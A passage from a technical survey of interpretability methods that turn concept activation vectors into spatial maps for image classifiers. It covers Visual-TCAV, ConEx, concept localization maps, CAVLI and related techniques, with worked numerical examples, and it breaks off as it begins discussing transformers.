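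Maps of this kind go back at least to *Exploring Concept Contribution Spatially* (Wang and Lee, 2022). Wang and Lee split the example images' feature maps into single cells and trained a linear classifier to tell cells of the concept's images from cells of other images. The resulting spatial activation concept vector has one weight per channel, without any pooling. The procedure treats every cell of a positive example as showing the concept, which suits close-ups of textures better than photographs where the concept fills only part of the image, such as a striped cat on a sofa. Wang and Lee drew one map from the cells' activations, to show where the concept is, and another from the gradients of the class output, to show where it contributes. The gradient map shows conceptual sensitivity for each cell and has the same weaknesses as the original measure. Many networks average their last feature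 maps and compute the logits as weighted sums of the averages. At that layer the gradient is the same in every cell, so the gradient map would have the same value everywhere.

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) weighted feature maps in the same way, using vectors they had found without labelled examples. They called the results "concept activation maps" and turned them into masks by keeping values above the 80th percentile. *CE-FAM* (2025) also represents a concept as a weighted combination of activation maps.

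### How Visual-TCAV draws and scales its map

De Santis and colleagues first described Visual-TCAV in 2024 and published a revised version in 2026. The method starts from the difference between the mean activations of the concept's example images and of negative examples. In the experiments with everyday objects, the negative examples were 500 random photographs. De Santis and colleagues chose this method over a linear classifier because Martin and Weller had found that it produced more consistent vectors. The example images came from a collection of textures (120 images per concept), search engines (30) or an image generator (200). The generator needed only the concept's name as a prompt, but someone still had to remove the faulty images.

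The method then pools the vector, takes the weighted sum of the channels in each cell, and replaces negative values with zero, as already described. A value of 6 in the resulting map means little unless one knows what values the concept usually produces. Stretching each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1 is easy, but it gives even a photograph without stripes a cell at full brightness. In De Santis and colleagues' tests with planted tags, such maps did light up far more on images without the tag.

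Visual-TCAV instead takes its bounds from the example images. It computes a raw map for each of them and summarises the map with the contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squares divided by the sum:

$$\text{chmean}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i}$$

Squaring gives the large values most of the weight. For the map with the values 0, 6, 0 and 1, the ordinary mean is 1.75 and the contraharmonic mean is 37/7, or about 5.3. A small striped object in a large empty picture therefore still produces a high contraharmonic mean, while the ordinary mean would be low. The maximum would also be high, but it depends on a single cell.

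The upper bound $u$ is the median of these values over the positive examples, and the lower bound $\ell$ is the median over the negative examples. Visual-TCAV clips the map to the range between the bounds and rescales it:

$$\hat M_{ij} = \frac{\min(\max(M_{ij},\, \ell),\, u) - \ell}{u - \ell}$$

If $\ell$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 4.5, the cell with 6 goes to 1, the cell with 1 goes to 0.125, and the other two go to 0. A cell at 1 responds at least as strongly as the strong regions of a typical example image, and a cell at 0 responds no more than the strong regions of a typical random photograph. This makes maps comparable between images, but it also makes them depend on the examples. If the positives are close-ups of zebra hide, $u$ will be high, and the faint stripes of a shirt may hardly show. The formula also only works if there is a gap between $\ell$ and $u$. If the layer doesn't encode the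 concept, positive and negative examples produce similar maps, and the denominator shrinks towards zero.

The map is used to detect the concept, and the difference of means is the poorer vector for detection because it doesn't cancel distractors such as lighting. A well-lit position without the concept can therefore get a higher value than a dim position with it, and changing the bounds doesn't fix this. How often this matters depends on how strong the distractors are in the layer. If a concept map follows the lighting of a scene, the vector is a more likely cause than the network.

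### How Visual-TCAV turns the map into an attribution

The map is the same for every class, so Visual-TCAV uses a separate step to measure how much the concept contributed to a particular class, such as "zebra". It applies integrated gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels, with a baseline in which every activation is zero. This gives one number, $\text{IG}^k_{ijc}$, for each channel in each cell. By completeness, these numbers sum to the difference between the image's logit for class $k$ and the baseline's, at any layer. ICS also follows a path through a layer's activations, but it projects everything onto the CAV and uses the probability instead of the logit. Visual-TCAV first assigns each activation a share of the logit and brings in the concept afterwards.

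Suppose that in the 2 × 2 example the rest of the network adds the sum of the first channel to half the sum of the second, so that the logit for "zebra" is 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. For a weighted sum with a zero baseline, each activation's attribution is its value times its weight. Channel 1 gets 3 at the top right and 1 at the bottom right, and channel 2 gets 0.5, 1 and 0.5 in its three active cells, which add up to the logit of 6.

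The first of three remaining steps to the score puts the attributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Visual-TCAV computes how far each class's logit rises above its baseline and divides that rise by the largest rise among all classes. It then drops the negative attributions and scales the positive ones so that they sum to the result for class $k$. If the "zebra" logit rises most, its positive attributions must sum to 1, so each is divided by 6 here.

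Next come the channel weights. Visual-TCAV sets the negative entries of the pooled CAV to zero and divides the rest by the largest, so (2, −1) becomes (1, 0). Finally, it multiplies the weighted attributions by the concept map and sums over the grid:

$$a = \sum_{i,j} \hat M_{ij} \sum_c \hat p_c\, \widehat{\text{IG}}^k_{ijc}$$

In the example, the top right cell contributes 1 × 0.5 and the bottom right cell 0.125 × 0.167, so the attribution of "striped" to "zebra" is about 0.52.

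Multiplying by the map keeps absent concepts from receiving attribution. In an image of a golf ball on a kitchen table, something else green may activate some channels that respond to grass, and those channels may well have raised the logit. If the map for "grass" is blank, its attribution is still zero. Two concepts can also have nearly the same map but very different attributions, because their channel weights differ, so the method can separate a golf ball's dimples from its round shape. In one of De Santis and colleagues' examples, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" logit by this measure.

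The score measures evidence for the class that passes through channels the concept tends to activate, in places where the concept seems to be present. This is a reasonable proxy for the concept's effect, but not the same thing. For example, if a channel responds to both stripes and fences, and a zebra stands behind a fence, all of that channel's evidence in those cells counts toward "striped".

The rescaling has side effects too. It divides by the largest rise among all the classes, so the score for one class depends on the others. If the logit of some other class had risen by 12, the attribution of "striped" to "zebra" would be 0.26 instead of 0.52, even with the same evidence for zebra. Negative attributions also drop out, so the score can't show that a concept counted against a class, while a TCAV score near 0 at least hints at it.

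De Santis and colleagues tested how much their settings affect the attributions, using five pairs of a concept and a class, such as "striped" for zebras and "waffled" for waffle irons, in seven layers of three networks. Replacing the zero baseline with noise or with the average feature map of random images changed the attributions by 0.009 to 0.027 on average, depending on the network. The ranking of images by attribution hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.97 to 0.99. Cutting the integral from 300 steps to 20 changed the attributions by an average of at most 0.002 and, for one network, reduced the running time for 200 images from 16 minutes to two and a half. All five concepts are close to defining features of their classes, so the test doesn't cover faint or incidental concepts, for which an error of 0.02 could be as large as the score.

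The number of example images made little difference. Using 30 images instead of the full 120 for "striped" or 75 for "steeple" changed the average attribution over 50 test photographs by less than 0.01, though the change for any single photograph may be larger. Mixing 30 random pictures into 30 real examples raised the attribution slightly, partly because the random pictures lower the upper bound of the map.

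### Why the attributions do not add up across concepts

A single attribution can't exceed 1, since the map and the channel weights lie between 0 and 1 and the rescaled attributions sum to at most 1. The attributions for several concepts can add up to more than 1, because each is computed from the same evidence with its own weights, without subtracting what has already been attributed to other concepts.

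A second concept, "animal coat", has the pooled CAV (2, 2), so its channel weights after rescaling are (1, 1). If its map is at full strength in all four cells, it scores the full 1.0, which adds to the 0.52 for "striped" to make 1.52. Both scores are correct by the method's definition, because the stripes are part of the coat and their evidence counts for both concepts. De Santis and colleagues give the example of "car" and "wheel" and warn against reading the attributions as a breakdown of the prediction.

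Dividing by the largest weight adds to the problem. If a concept has similar weights on many channels, this scaling preserves most of the evidence in those channels, but if one channel dominates, it preserves little of the evidence in the others. Concepts with widely spread weights therefore tend to score higher, so a difference between two concepts' scores partly reflects how their weights are spread.

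A sum well below 1 does not prove that a concept is missing from the analyst's list. The evidence may be in channels where all the tested concepts have low weights, which would suggest a missing concept, or in cells where the maps have only intermediate values. The method can't distinguish these cases, and De Santis and colleagues say it can't verify whether a set of concepts is exhaustive.

### How ConEx automates the examples

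A user of Visual-TCAV has to think of a concept and collect pictures of it that, ideally, have nothing else in common. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), short for "concept-based explanations", uses other models for these tasks. It draws maps only for convolutional networks.

The language model GPT-4o lists visible attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", "wavy fur" and "friendly expression" for the golden retriever. GroundedSAM, a model that takes a phrase and an image and outlines the matching region, then searches the photographs of the class for each attribute. ConEx keeps an attribute if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the photographs and the outlined regions overlap the object with an average intersection over union (IoU) of at least 20%. This left 3,602 concepts for the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 348 for a collection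 of bird species.

The overlap rule keeps out vague or misplaced attributes, but it also tends to keep out the background. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, ConEx would probably drop "water" before the explanation starts, because it overlaps poorly with the boat's outline. Elisha and colleagues hope that grounding explanations in coherent concepts will reduce the influence of spurious correlations. But if the network relies on such a correlation, the explanation should include it. Visual-TCAV can test "water" if the user thinks of it.

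For each concept that passes, ConEx takes 100 outlined regions as positive examples and 100 regions of other concepts as negative ones. It needs the activations of these regions without their surroundings, but simple cropping affects the activations. Painting everything outside a beak black creates a sharp edge that the network responds to as it would to any other shape, so the activations represent the black border as well as the beak.

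ConEx instead uses layer-wise masking, a technique by Balasubramanian and Feizi. The mask passes through the network with the image, and each layer keeps only activations that come from unmasked pixels. Filters at the edge of the region still need input from outside it, so ConEx fills the pixels just outside with the average of their unmasked neighbours, working outwards until the filters have enough pixels to cover. It does this only at the first layer, which preserves the outlines of small parts, such as eyes.

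The CAV is again the difference of means, this time between the two sets of regions. In Elisha and colleagues' comparison, vectors built from regions had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with new examples of their concept, compared with 0.59 for vectors built from whole images. The new examples were also masked regions, which favours the vectors built from regions.

### How ConEx scores and combines its concepts

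From the CAV to the raw map, ConEx proceeds like Visual-TCAV: it pools over positions, takes the weighted sum in each cell and cuts off at zero. The scale is different. ConEx averages the feature maps of all the positive examples into one centroid, computes the centroid's concept map and divides by its highest value:

$$M_{ij} = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{M'_{ij}}{\max_{i,j} M'_{ij}(\mu^+)}\right)$$

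Here $M'$ is the raw map after the cut-off and $\mu^+$ is the centroid. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Elisha and colleagues present this scaling as an advantage that allows comparisons across concepts and images, but Visual-TCAV's bounds are also fixed for each concept and allow the same comparisons. ConEx has no lower bound, so weak responses like those random photographs produce remain visible.

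Averaging before taking the maximum can also set the threshold for full strength too low. Suppose two positive examples have maps that are 0 everywhere except one cell of 6, at the top left in one and the bottom right in the other. The centroid's map has 3 in both places, so its maximum is 3. A new image then reaches full strength with half the response of either example. The effect grows as the position varies more among the examples. Visual-TCAV avoids it by summarising each example's map before combining them.

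To bring in the class, ConEx uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts with the class logit and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Write $S^k_{ijc}$ for the relevance that arrives at channel $c$ in one cell. The concept importance map is

$$\text{CIM}_{ij} = M_{ij}\sum_c \max(0,\, p_c)\,S^k_{ijc}$$

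This has the same structure as Visual-TCAV's attribution before the final sum. Both multiply a concept map by channel-weighted evidence for the class. A cell is bright only if the network detects the concept there and uses those channels for the class.

Elisha and colleagues found that LRP worked better in this role than three other attribution methods, which did not include integrated gradients. They suggest this is because LRP passes through several layers. At the last convolutional layer, where ConEx operates, choosing between LRP and integrated gradients may hardly matter. If the rest of the network only averages the feature maps and takes a weighted sum, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both equal activation times weight, apart from small corrections. In the 2 × 2 example, both give channel 1 a relevance of 3 at the top right and 1 at the bottom right.

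The last ingredient has no counterpart in Visual-TCAV. ConEx blanks out the parts of the image where the concept map is above its own mean, runs the network again and computes the relative drop in the class's probability:

$$w_k = \frac{p_k(x) - p_k(x\setminus\text{concept})}{p_k(x)}$$

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the weight is 0.33. The final explanation for the class is a single map, the sum of the importance maps of all its named concepts, each multiplied by its weight. Elisha and colleagues also tried filling the regions with noise, blur or patches from other photographs, and found the same trends in their comparisons with other methods.

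The weight can understate a region's importance because of saturation, the problem that integrated gradients were meant to solve. In the 2 × 2 example, blanking out the top right cell halves the logit from 6 to 3. For a classifier with two classes, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953, so a region that contributed half of the logit gets a weight of 0.045. Redundancy has a similar effect. If the beak and the wings are each enough to identify a bird, hiding either one changes the probability little, so both get low weights.

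The weight also measures a region more than a concept. "Yellow beak" and "long beak" will highlight the same cells, and blanking them out removes both the colour and the length. Only the channel weights in the importance map can separate the two concepts. The threshold is each map's own mean, so unless a map is completely even, some cells lie above it and ConEx hides part of the image even when it has barely detected the concept.

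The table sets out the differences between the two methods.

| | Visual-TCAV | ConEx |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the concepts | The user | GPT-4o, with a filter based on GroundedSAM |
| Examples | Whole images | Outlined regions, masked at every layer |
| Negative examples | Usually random photographs | Regions of other concepts |
| Full strength on the map | Typical strong response in the positive examples | Peak of the averaged positive examples |
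| Blank on the map | Typical strong response in the negative examples, or less | Zero or less |
| Evidence for the class | Integrated gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Result for one image | A map and a number for each concept | One map per class, with concepts weighted by occlusion |

### Coarse grids, wide views and backgrounds

The grid of the chosen layer limits how precisely both methods can locate a concept. In the network that De Santis and colleagues trained for their tests with planted tags, the last three convolutional layers had grids of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 cells. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell of the coarsest grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, which is larger than a bird's eye or a dimple on a golf ball in most pictures. The published heat maps look smoother because the software enlarges them by interpolation and often blurs them.

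Moving to an earlier layer gives a finer map but may lose the concept. In De Santis and colleagues' examples, earlier layers gave a more detailed map for "pews" in a church but barely detected "car". Attributions usually grow towards the output, though for "golf ball" the concepts "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes had larger attributions in an earlier layer. Visual-TCAV therefore reports results for several layers side by side, and the user has to decide which to trust. ConEx always uses the last layer, where the grid is coarsest.

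A cell also depends on more of the image than the block it covers. Each convolution uses neighbouring cells, so the region that can influence a cell, called its receptive field, grows with each layer and can cover most of the image in deep networks. A bright cell shows where in the grid the network represents the concept, but the pixels responsible may lie some distance away. Wang and Lee argued that treating each cell separately removes interference from the background, but this is true only to the extent that the cell's receptive field excludes the background.

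Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their maps for "building" often lit up in the wrong place, an upper corner of the photograph. They suspect that the vector had picked up a cue for outdoor scenes, perhaps the presence of sky. To explain why only a corner lit up instead of the whole sky, they tentatively suggest that the network can derive absolute position from the artificial border that convolutions add around an image. Pooling the vector made the pattern much rarer but did not eliminate it.

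The example images are another source of error, because a map's accuracy depends on its vector. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how much a CAV can depend on the background, using 148 kinds of object and a standard network. For "horse", for example, they first trained an ordinary classifier on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without. They then collected horseless photographs that this classifier had misclassified as containing horses, and trained a second classifier to distinguish these from other horseless photographs. Across all the objects, the second classifiers detected the real object in new photographs with an average accuracy of 74%, even though none of their training photographs contained it. The ordinary classifiers averaged 81%, and guessing would give 50%.

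The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room. Some of the overlap comes from the procedure, because the first classifier chose the training photographs for the second. Some may also be legitimate, since cows and horses look alike as well as sharing pastures. But in the maps, the vectors for "car" responded to stretches of road as well as to wheels, which is consistent with the similarity scores.

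The difference of means, which both Visual-TCAV and ConEx use, is slow to correct such errors. If 99 of 100 car pictures include a road, the one exception barely changes the average, while a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. Visual-TCAV is fully exposed to these errors because it uses whole images. De Santis and colleagues suggest using the concept maps to check the vector, and a map for "car" that covers the road would reveal the problem. The check fails when the unwanted feature occupies the same place as the concept, as red does with stripes in a set of red striped shirts.

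ConEx removes the surroundings from its examples, which should help with backgrounds such as roads and pastures. This doesn't help with features inside the outline, and it relies on GroundedSAM to draw that outline correctly. ConEx also learns the vector from activations computed from the beak alone, but then applies it to an unmasked photograph, where every cell of the last layer depends on much of the bird and the branch it sits on.

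## Maps made by tracing the concept score back to pixels or by hiding parts of the image

A position-by-position map is only as fine as the grid of its layer, and the pixels behind a bright cell may lie some distance away from it. Other methods go all the way back to the pixels. They treat the concept score as if it were an output of the network. For an image $x$ with activations $f(x)$, a CAV $v$ and the concept classifier's constant term $c$, the score is

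$$s(x) = v\cdot f(x) + c$$

The concept score $s(x)$ is a single number computed from pixels, just like a logit, so any method that attributes a logit to pixels can attribute $s(x)$ too. The layers above the chosen layer don't affect $s(x)$, so a map of it shows which pixels the detection of the concept depends on, but not whether the prediction depends on the concept.

### Concept Localization Maps

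Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, proposed one version of this idea based on gradients and one based on hiding parts of the image. (Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues later used the name "concept localization maps" for their position-by-position maps as well.)

The gradient version, g-CLM, first discards most of the layer. It keeps only the activations whose CAV weights are above the 90th percentile, which would be about 205 in a layer of 2,048, because the others have little influence on the concept classifier. It then makes 15 copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, and computes how fast the retained activations change with every pixel. Gradients vary erratically from pixel to pixel, and combining several noisy copies smooths them. One variant averages the squared gradients:

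$$M_i = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\left(\frac{\partial f_C(x+g_j)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Here $f_C$ stands for the retained activations, $g_j$ for the noise added to copy $j$, and $M_i$ for the map's value at pixel $i$. The other variant uses the variance of the gradients instead. Both variants need 15 forward and backward passes through the lower part of the network.

Squares and variances are never negative, so a pixel that weakens the concept looks the same on the map as one that strengthens it. The formula also uses the CAV's weights only to select activations, so an activation that barely passed the threshold counts as much as the one with the largest weight. This may partly explain why g-CLM often highlighted other shapes along with the right one.

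The perturbation version, p-CLM, slides a black square of 30 × 30 pixels across the photograph in steps of 10 pixels, runs the network at each position, and records how much the concept score falls. It needs no gradients. With these settings, up to nine squares cover any given pixel, and a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes 20 × 20 = 400 runs. Halving the step would roughly quadruple that number. On synthetic images, p-CLM found an average of 68% of the concept's area, compared with 38% and 36% for the two gradient variants.

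However, a black square does more than remove the concept. In those synthetic images, the concepts were small shapes inside a larger coloured one, so a square over a concept also blacked out part of the larger shape. In an ordinary photograph, the square is a new object. On a bald man's scalp it might look like hair, which would lower the score for "bald" more than losing the region alone would. Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge that hiding regions can distort the scores, and suggest filling the regions with plausible content instead.

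The maps can also show that a CAV is badly named. When Lucieri and colleagues applied the method to a network that classified celebrities' faces as male or female, the maps for "sideburns" covered beards in general. Distinguishing styles of facial hair does little to help with that classification.

### Applying any attribution method to a concept

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe how to adapt any method that attributes a model's output to its input features by replacing the output with a measure of the concept. Their measure isn't based on a single direction, because they doubt that a concept always has one. For example, tigers and zebras have stripes, while lions and cows don't. If a layer places tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square and lions and cows at the other two, no flat boundary can separate the striped animals from the plain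 ones, even though each species is easy to separate from the rest.

They instead measure how close an image's activations are to those of the examples. With $N$ positive examples $x_n^+$ and $N$ negative examples $x_n^-$, the concept density is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa\big(f(x), f(x_n^+)\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa\big(f(x), f(x_n^-)\big)$$

where the kernel $\kappa$ is a function that is large for activations close together and small for activations far apart. If $\kappa$ is simply the dot product, the formula becomes $f(x)$ times the difference between the two means, which is the concept score from a difference-of-means CAV. The maps of a CAV are in this sense a special case.

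Crabbé and van der Schaar applied integrated gradients to $\rho$. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so the pixel attributions sum to $\rho(x) - \rho(x')$, where $x'$ is a baseline image. A pixel with a positive attribution brings the image closer to the concept's examples, and one with a negative attribution moves it further away. They used a black image as the baseline for handwritten digits, which have black backgrounds, and a heavily blurred copy of each photograph for birds.

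The density takes longer to compute with more examples, because each evaluation compares the image with all of them. Crabbé and van der Schaar first tried using only the examples that define the boundary of their concept classifier, but most images were too far from all of these, and the attributions often vanished. They went back to using all the examples and limited each set to 250.

One of their experiments has a known right answer, though it uses a table of patients instead of images. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and used the five grades of the disease as concepts. Doctors calculate the grade from two Gleason scores, which rate how abnormal the tumour tissue looks. The network received these scores but not the grade. In the attributions for the grades, the two Gleason scores were the most important inputs overall, as they should have been.

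For images, one test was whether the maps were specific to each concept. The concept maps correlated only weakly with ordinary integrated gradients for the class (less than 0.25 in absolute value), but random maps would be uncorrelated too. The correlations between maps for different concepts are more persuasive. Most were weak, but "loop" and "curvature" in digits had a correlation of 0.71, and "striped back" and "solid back" in birds had a correlation of about −0.86. The network should use the same pixels for both concepts in each of these pairs.

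The maps were less successful at staying within a part of a bird. Some of those for "black breast" and "white breast" highlighted pixels outside the breast. This may be because the training examples are whole photographs labelled by breast colour. They don't show the concept classifier where the breast is, and a white belly may be almost as good a clue as a white breast. Crabbé and van der Schaar, who found the result surprising, suggest adding outlines of the part to the training examples. Position-by-position maps can also extend beyond the named part. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's entire body.

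How well a map locates a concept also depends on which score it explains. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tested nine attribution methods and found that maps matched the annotated regions better when they explained a score built from the strongest concept signals in that input, rather than alignment with a vector averaged over many examples.

### Relevance that passes through both the class and the concept

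To include the class in a pixel map, one can start from its logit and keep only the evidence related to the concept. In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) do this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which ConEx uses down to the last convolutional layer. They run LRP from the output to the layer where they learned the CAV, project that layer's relevance onto the CAV, and propagate the projected relevance down to the pixels. Since LRP needs only one backward pass, this takes far less computation than hiding hundreds of regions.

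In ordinary LRP, the total relevance ideally stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values sum to the logit. The projection breaks this rule. If two channels receive relevances of 3 and 1 and the CAV is (1, 0), only the 3 continues to the pixels, which then sum to 3 instead of 4. Motzkus and colleagues consider this reasonable because the projection is supposed to filter out evidence unrelated to the concept.

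The method is designed for object detectors, networks that find and label several objects in an image. A user can apply it to everything the network detected, a group of objects, or a single one. In the paper's example for "wheel", the ordinary LRP map highlighted the whole object, while the filtered map concentrated on the wheels. According to the paper, the maps are convincing only if the layer encodes the concept as a direction and the network uses it for the image in question. A faint or scattered map is therefore hard to interpret, because the concept may be missing from the image, the network may not use it, or the CAV may be poor.

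*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* also filters relevance at an intermediate layer, but by channel instead of by CAV. It can add up each channel's relevance within a region of the image to produce an atlas of the concepts that matter most in each place. A person has to work out what each channel stands for. A channel is equivalent to a CAV with a single nonzero entry, which raises the question of whether a CAV that combines many channels works better.

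*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025), a paper on a software library of the same name, compares two maps for the concept "striped" in VGG16, an older convolutional network. One map came from the channel that responded most to stripes, and the other from a new form of propagation "based on the TCAV scores". A TCAV score usually describes a whole class, so for one image this presumably means the score or sensitivity calculated from the CAV. Poupart then replaced pixels with the image's average colour, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the class logit and the probability of the concept. By this test, the CAV's map was more faithful to the concept than the channel's.

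However, when Poupart looked at the CAV's map, it wasn't localised. A scattered map can do well in this test because replacing pixels all over a zebra ruins the pattern of stripes without marking the animal's edges. The test may also favour the CAV, because the concept probability used to judge the maps seems likely to come from a linear probe, and the CAV's map is derived from the same kind of vector. Poupart recommends adding tests of localisation and robustness. A single concept in one network is also a narrow basis for choosing between the methods.

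### CAVLI

CAVLI (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) takes the class into account by comparing two maps. It combines TCAV with LIME, which explains a single prediction by hiding random parts of the input and fitting a simple model to the results.

For images, the parts are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. CAVLI finds them with an algorithm called SLIC, which Shukla (2025) describes in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*. SLIC places cluster centres evenly across the image, assigns each pixel to the centre closest in colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until the patches stop changing.

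CAVLI then works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, each with a random subset of superpixels hidden.
2. Compute the conceptual sensitivity of the class to the concept for every copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this sensitivity from which superpixels are visible. Its coefficients form the concept map.
4. Record the network's output for the class on every copy and fit a second linear model to it. Its coefficients form the ordinary LIME map of the decision.
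5. Compute the correlation $\gamma$ between the two sets of coefficients.
6. Multiply $\gamma$ by the original image's conceptual sensitivity to get the Concept Dependency Score (CDS).

Suppose a photograph has three superpixels: a fence, a zebra and some grass. One channel of the network responds to stripes and another to the shape of an animal. The stripe channel is 2 over the fence, 3 over the zebra and 0 over the grass. Of the 3 over the zebra, 1 comes from the zebra's own pixels and 2 from the neighbouring grass, which lies within the cell's receptive field. The shape channel is 1 over the zebra and 0 elsewhere. The "zebra" logit multiplies the two channels in each cell and sums the products, so it is 3 × 1 = 3.

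The CAV for "striped" is 1 for the stripe channel in every cell and 0 for the shape channel, and it is not scaled to length one. The sensitivity to "striped" is then the sum of the shape channel, because the logit rises by that amount for each unit added to the stripe channel. The fence affects neither the sensitivity nor the logit, so each row below covers two of the eight possible copies.

| Visible superpixels (with or without the fence) | Sensitivity to "striped" | Logit for "zebra" |
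|---|---|---|
| Neither zebra nor grass | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra | 1 | 1 |
| Zebra and grass | 1 | 3 |

LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If all copies count equally, a superpixel's coefficient is the average value over copies where it is visible minus the average over copies where it is hidden. For the fence, the zebra and the grass, the concept map is (0, 1, 0) and the decision map is (0, 2, 1). Their correlation is 0.87, and the sensitivity of the full image is 1, so the CDS is 0.87.

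Shukla and colleagues interpret the concept map as showing how strongly the model associates each region with the concept. But in this example, the map follows the animal's shape, not its stripes. A plain brown horse in the same place would have the same concept map, because conceptual sensitivity doesn't depend on whether the concept is in the image.

The sign of the CDS is also hard to interpret, and a negative CDS doesn't mean that the concept counts against the class. As with ICS and a fixed baseline, "striped" and its exact opposite get the same score, because reversing the CAV changes the signs of both $\gamma$ and the final factor.

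Shukla and colleagues tested CAVLI on two ImageNet classes, with three networks and 100 images per set. They expected the average CDS to follow the TCAV score if the CDS captured how the networks' decisions depend on a concept. The table shows the average CDS for zebras, with the TCAV score in brackets.

| Network | Stripes | Grassland | Horse | Indoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 0.17 (0.78) | 0.26 (0.62) | 0.02 (0.41) | 0.13 (0.12) |
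| ResNet | 0.23 (0.87) | 0.26 (0.81) | 0.11 (0.51) | 0.11 (0.48) |
| InceptionNet | 0.45 (0.84) | 0.21 (0.71) | 0.16 (0.35) | −0.13 (0.43) |

In GoogleNet and ResNet, grassland has a higher CDS than stripes, while TCAV ranks stripes first. Shukla and colleagues' text describes the opposite CDS result, with stripes highest in these two networks and grassland highest in InceptionNet. The thesis repeats both the numbers and the description, so the mistake could be in either. For basketball, CDS and TCAV agree on the top concept in GoogleNet (jersey) and InceptionNet (ball) but not in ResNet. If the numbers are right, the two measures agree in only three of six cases overall. Even perfect agreement between averages wouldn't show that the score for any one photograph is right.

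The choice of layer also casts doubt on the maps. These experiments used the penultimate layer, where a logit's sensitivity to a concept is usually the same for every image, masked or not, so a map based on the logit would be blank. CAVLI presumably used the slope of the probability instead. With two classes, that slope is $p(1-p)$ times a constant for each concept, so the maps for different concepts would differ only in scale and sign. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow some other differences, but much of what the maps show may still be the network's confidence in the class.

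In another experiment, Shukla and colleagues trained a smile detector on celebrity photographs selected so that women were more often smiling and men more often not. The average CDS was 0.013 for smiling women, 0.007 for unsmiling women, 0.005 for unsmiling men and 0.004 for smiling men. They consider this consistent with the bias in the training set. But the differences are tiny, and it's hard to know whether the bias caused them without a comparison to a detector trained on balanced photographs.

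Shukla's thesis acknowledges that overlap between the two maps shows only an association. Skin colour and a smile cover much of the same area of the face, so both could get a high CDS even if only the smile affected the prediction.

### One photograph, three different maps

The maps also differ in meaning, as the photograph of the fence, the zebra and the grass shows. A position-by-position map, like those of De Santis and colleagues and Elisha and colleagues, displays the stripe channel in each cell before any rescaling, which is 2 for the fence, 3 for the zebra and 0 for the grass. Hiding each region in turn instead shows which pixels raise the concept score. The total score is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, and it falls to 3 without the fence, to 4 without the zebra and to 3 without the grass.

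| Map for "striped" | Fence | Zebra | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions that resemble the concept | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Pixels that raise the concept score | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| CAVLI's concept map | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LIME map of "zebra" | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The position map marks the zebra and the fence, because the network represents stripes in both places. It leaves out the grass, even though the grass supplies most of the stripe signal over the zebra. The pixel map includes the grass and ranks the zebra last. CAVLI's map and the LIME map are both positive only for the zebra, where sensitivity to the concept coincides with evidence for the class. Relevance propagation conditioned on "striped" would also leave out the fence, because the fence contributes nothing to the logit, but it would pass two thirds of the relevance in the zebra's stripe channel to the grass.

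Each of these maps is accurate about the quantity it displays, but the position map does not prove that the zebra's own pixels produced the signal, and the pixel map does not prove that the fence influenced the prediction. When a position map and a pixel map disagree, the analyst can hide the disputed region and draw the position map again. Hiding the grass lowers the value over the zebra from 3 to 1, so the network's response to stripes there depends heavily on the background.

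## Concept scores over text tokens and image patches

Language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers, which compute a separate list of activations for each text token or image patch instead of convolutional feature maps. A CAV can score each list much as it scores each cell of a convolutional layer.

### Tokens, patches and self-attention

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In an image, it is usually a square patch. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) ran their concept experiments on a vision transformer that cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels.

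The network turns each token into a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Many classifiers also add a classification token, which doesn't correspond to any word or patch. The layers add information from the other tokens to this token's vector, and the network computes the class logits from the vector's final value.

Self-attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token $i$, the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $u_i$, all vectors. It compares token $i$'s query with every token's key, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and adds the weighted sum of the values to token $i$'s vector:

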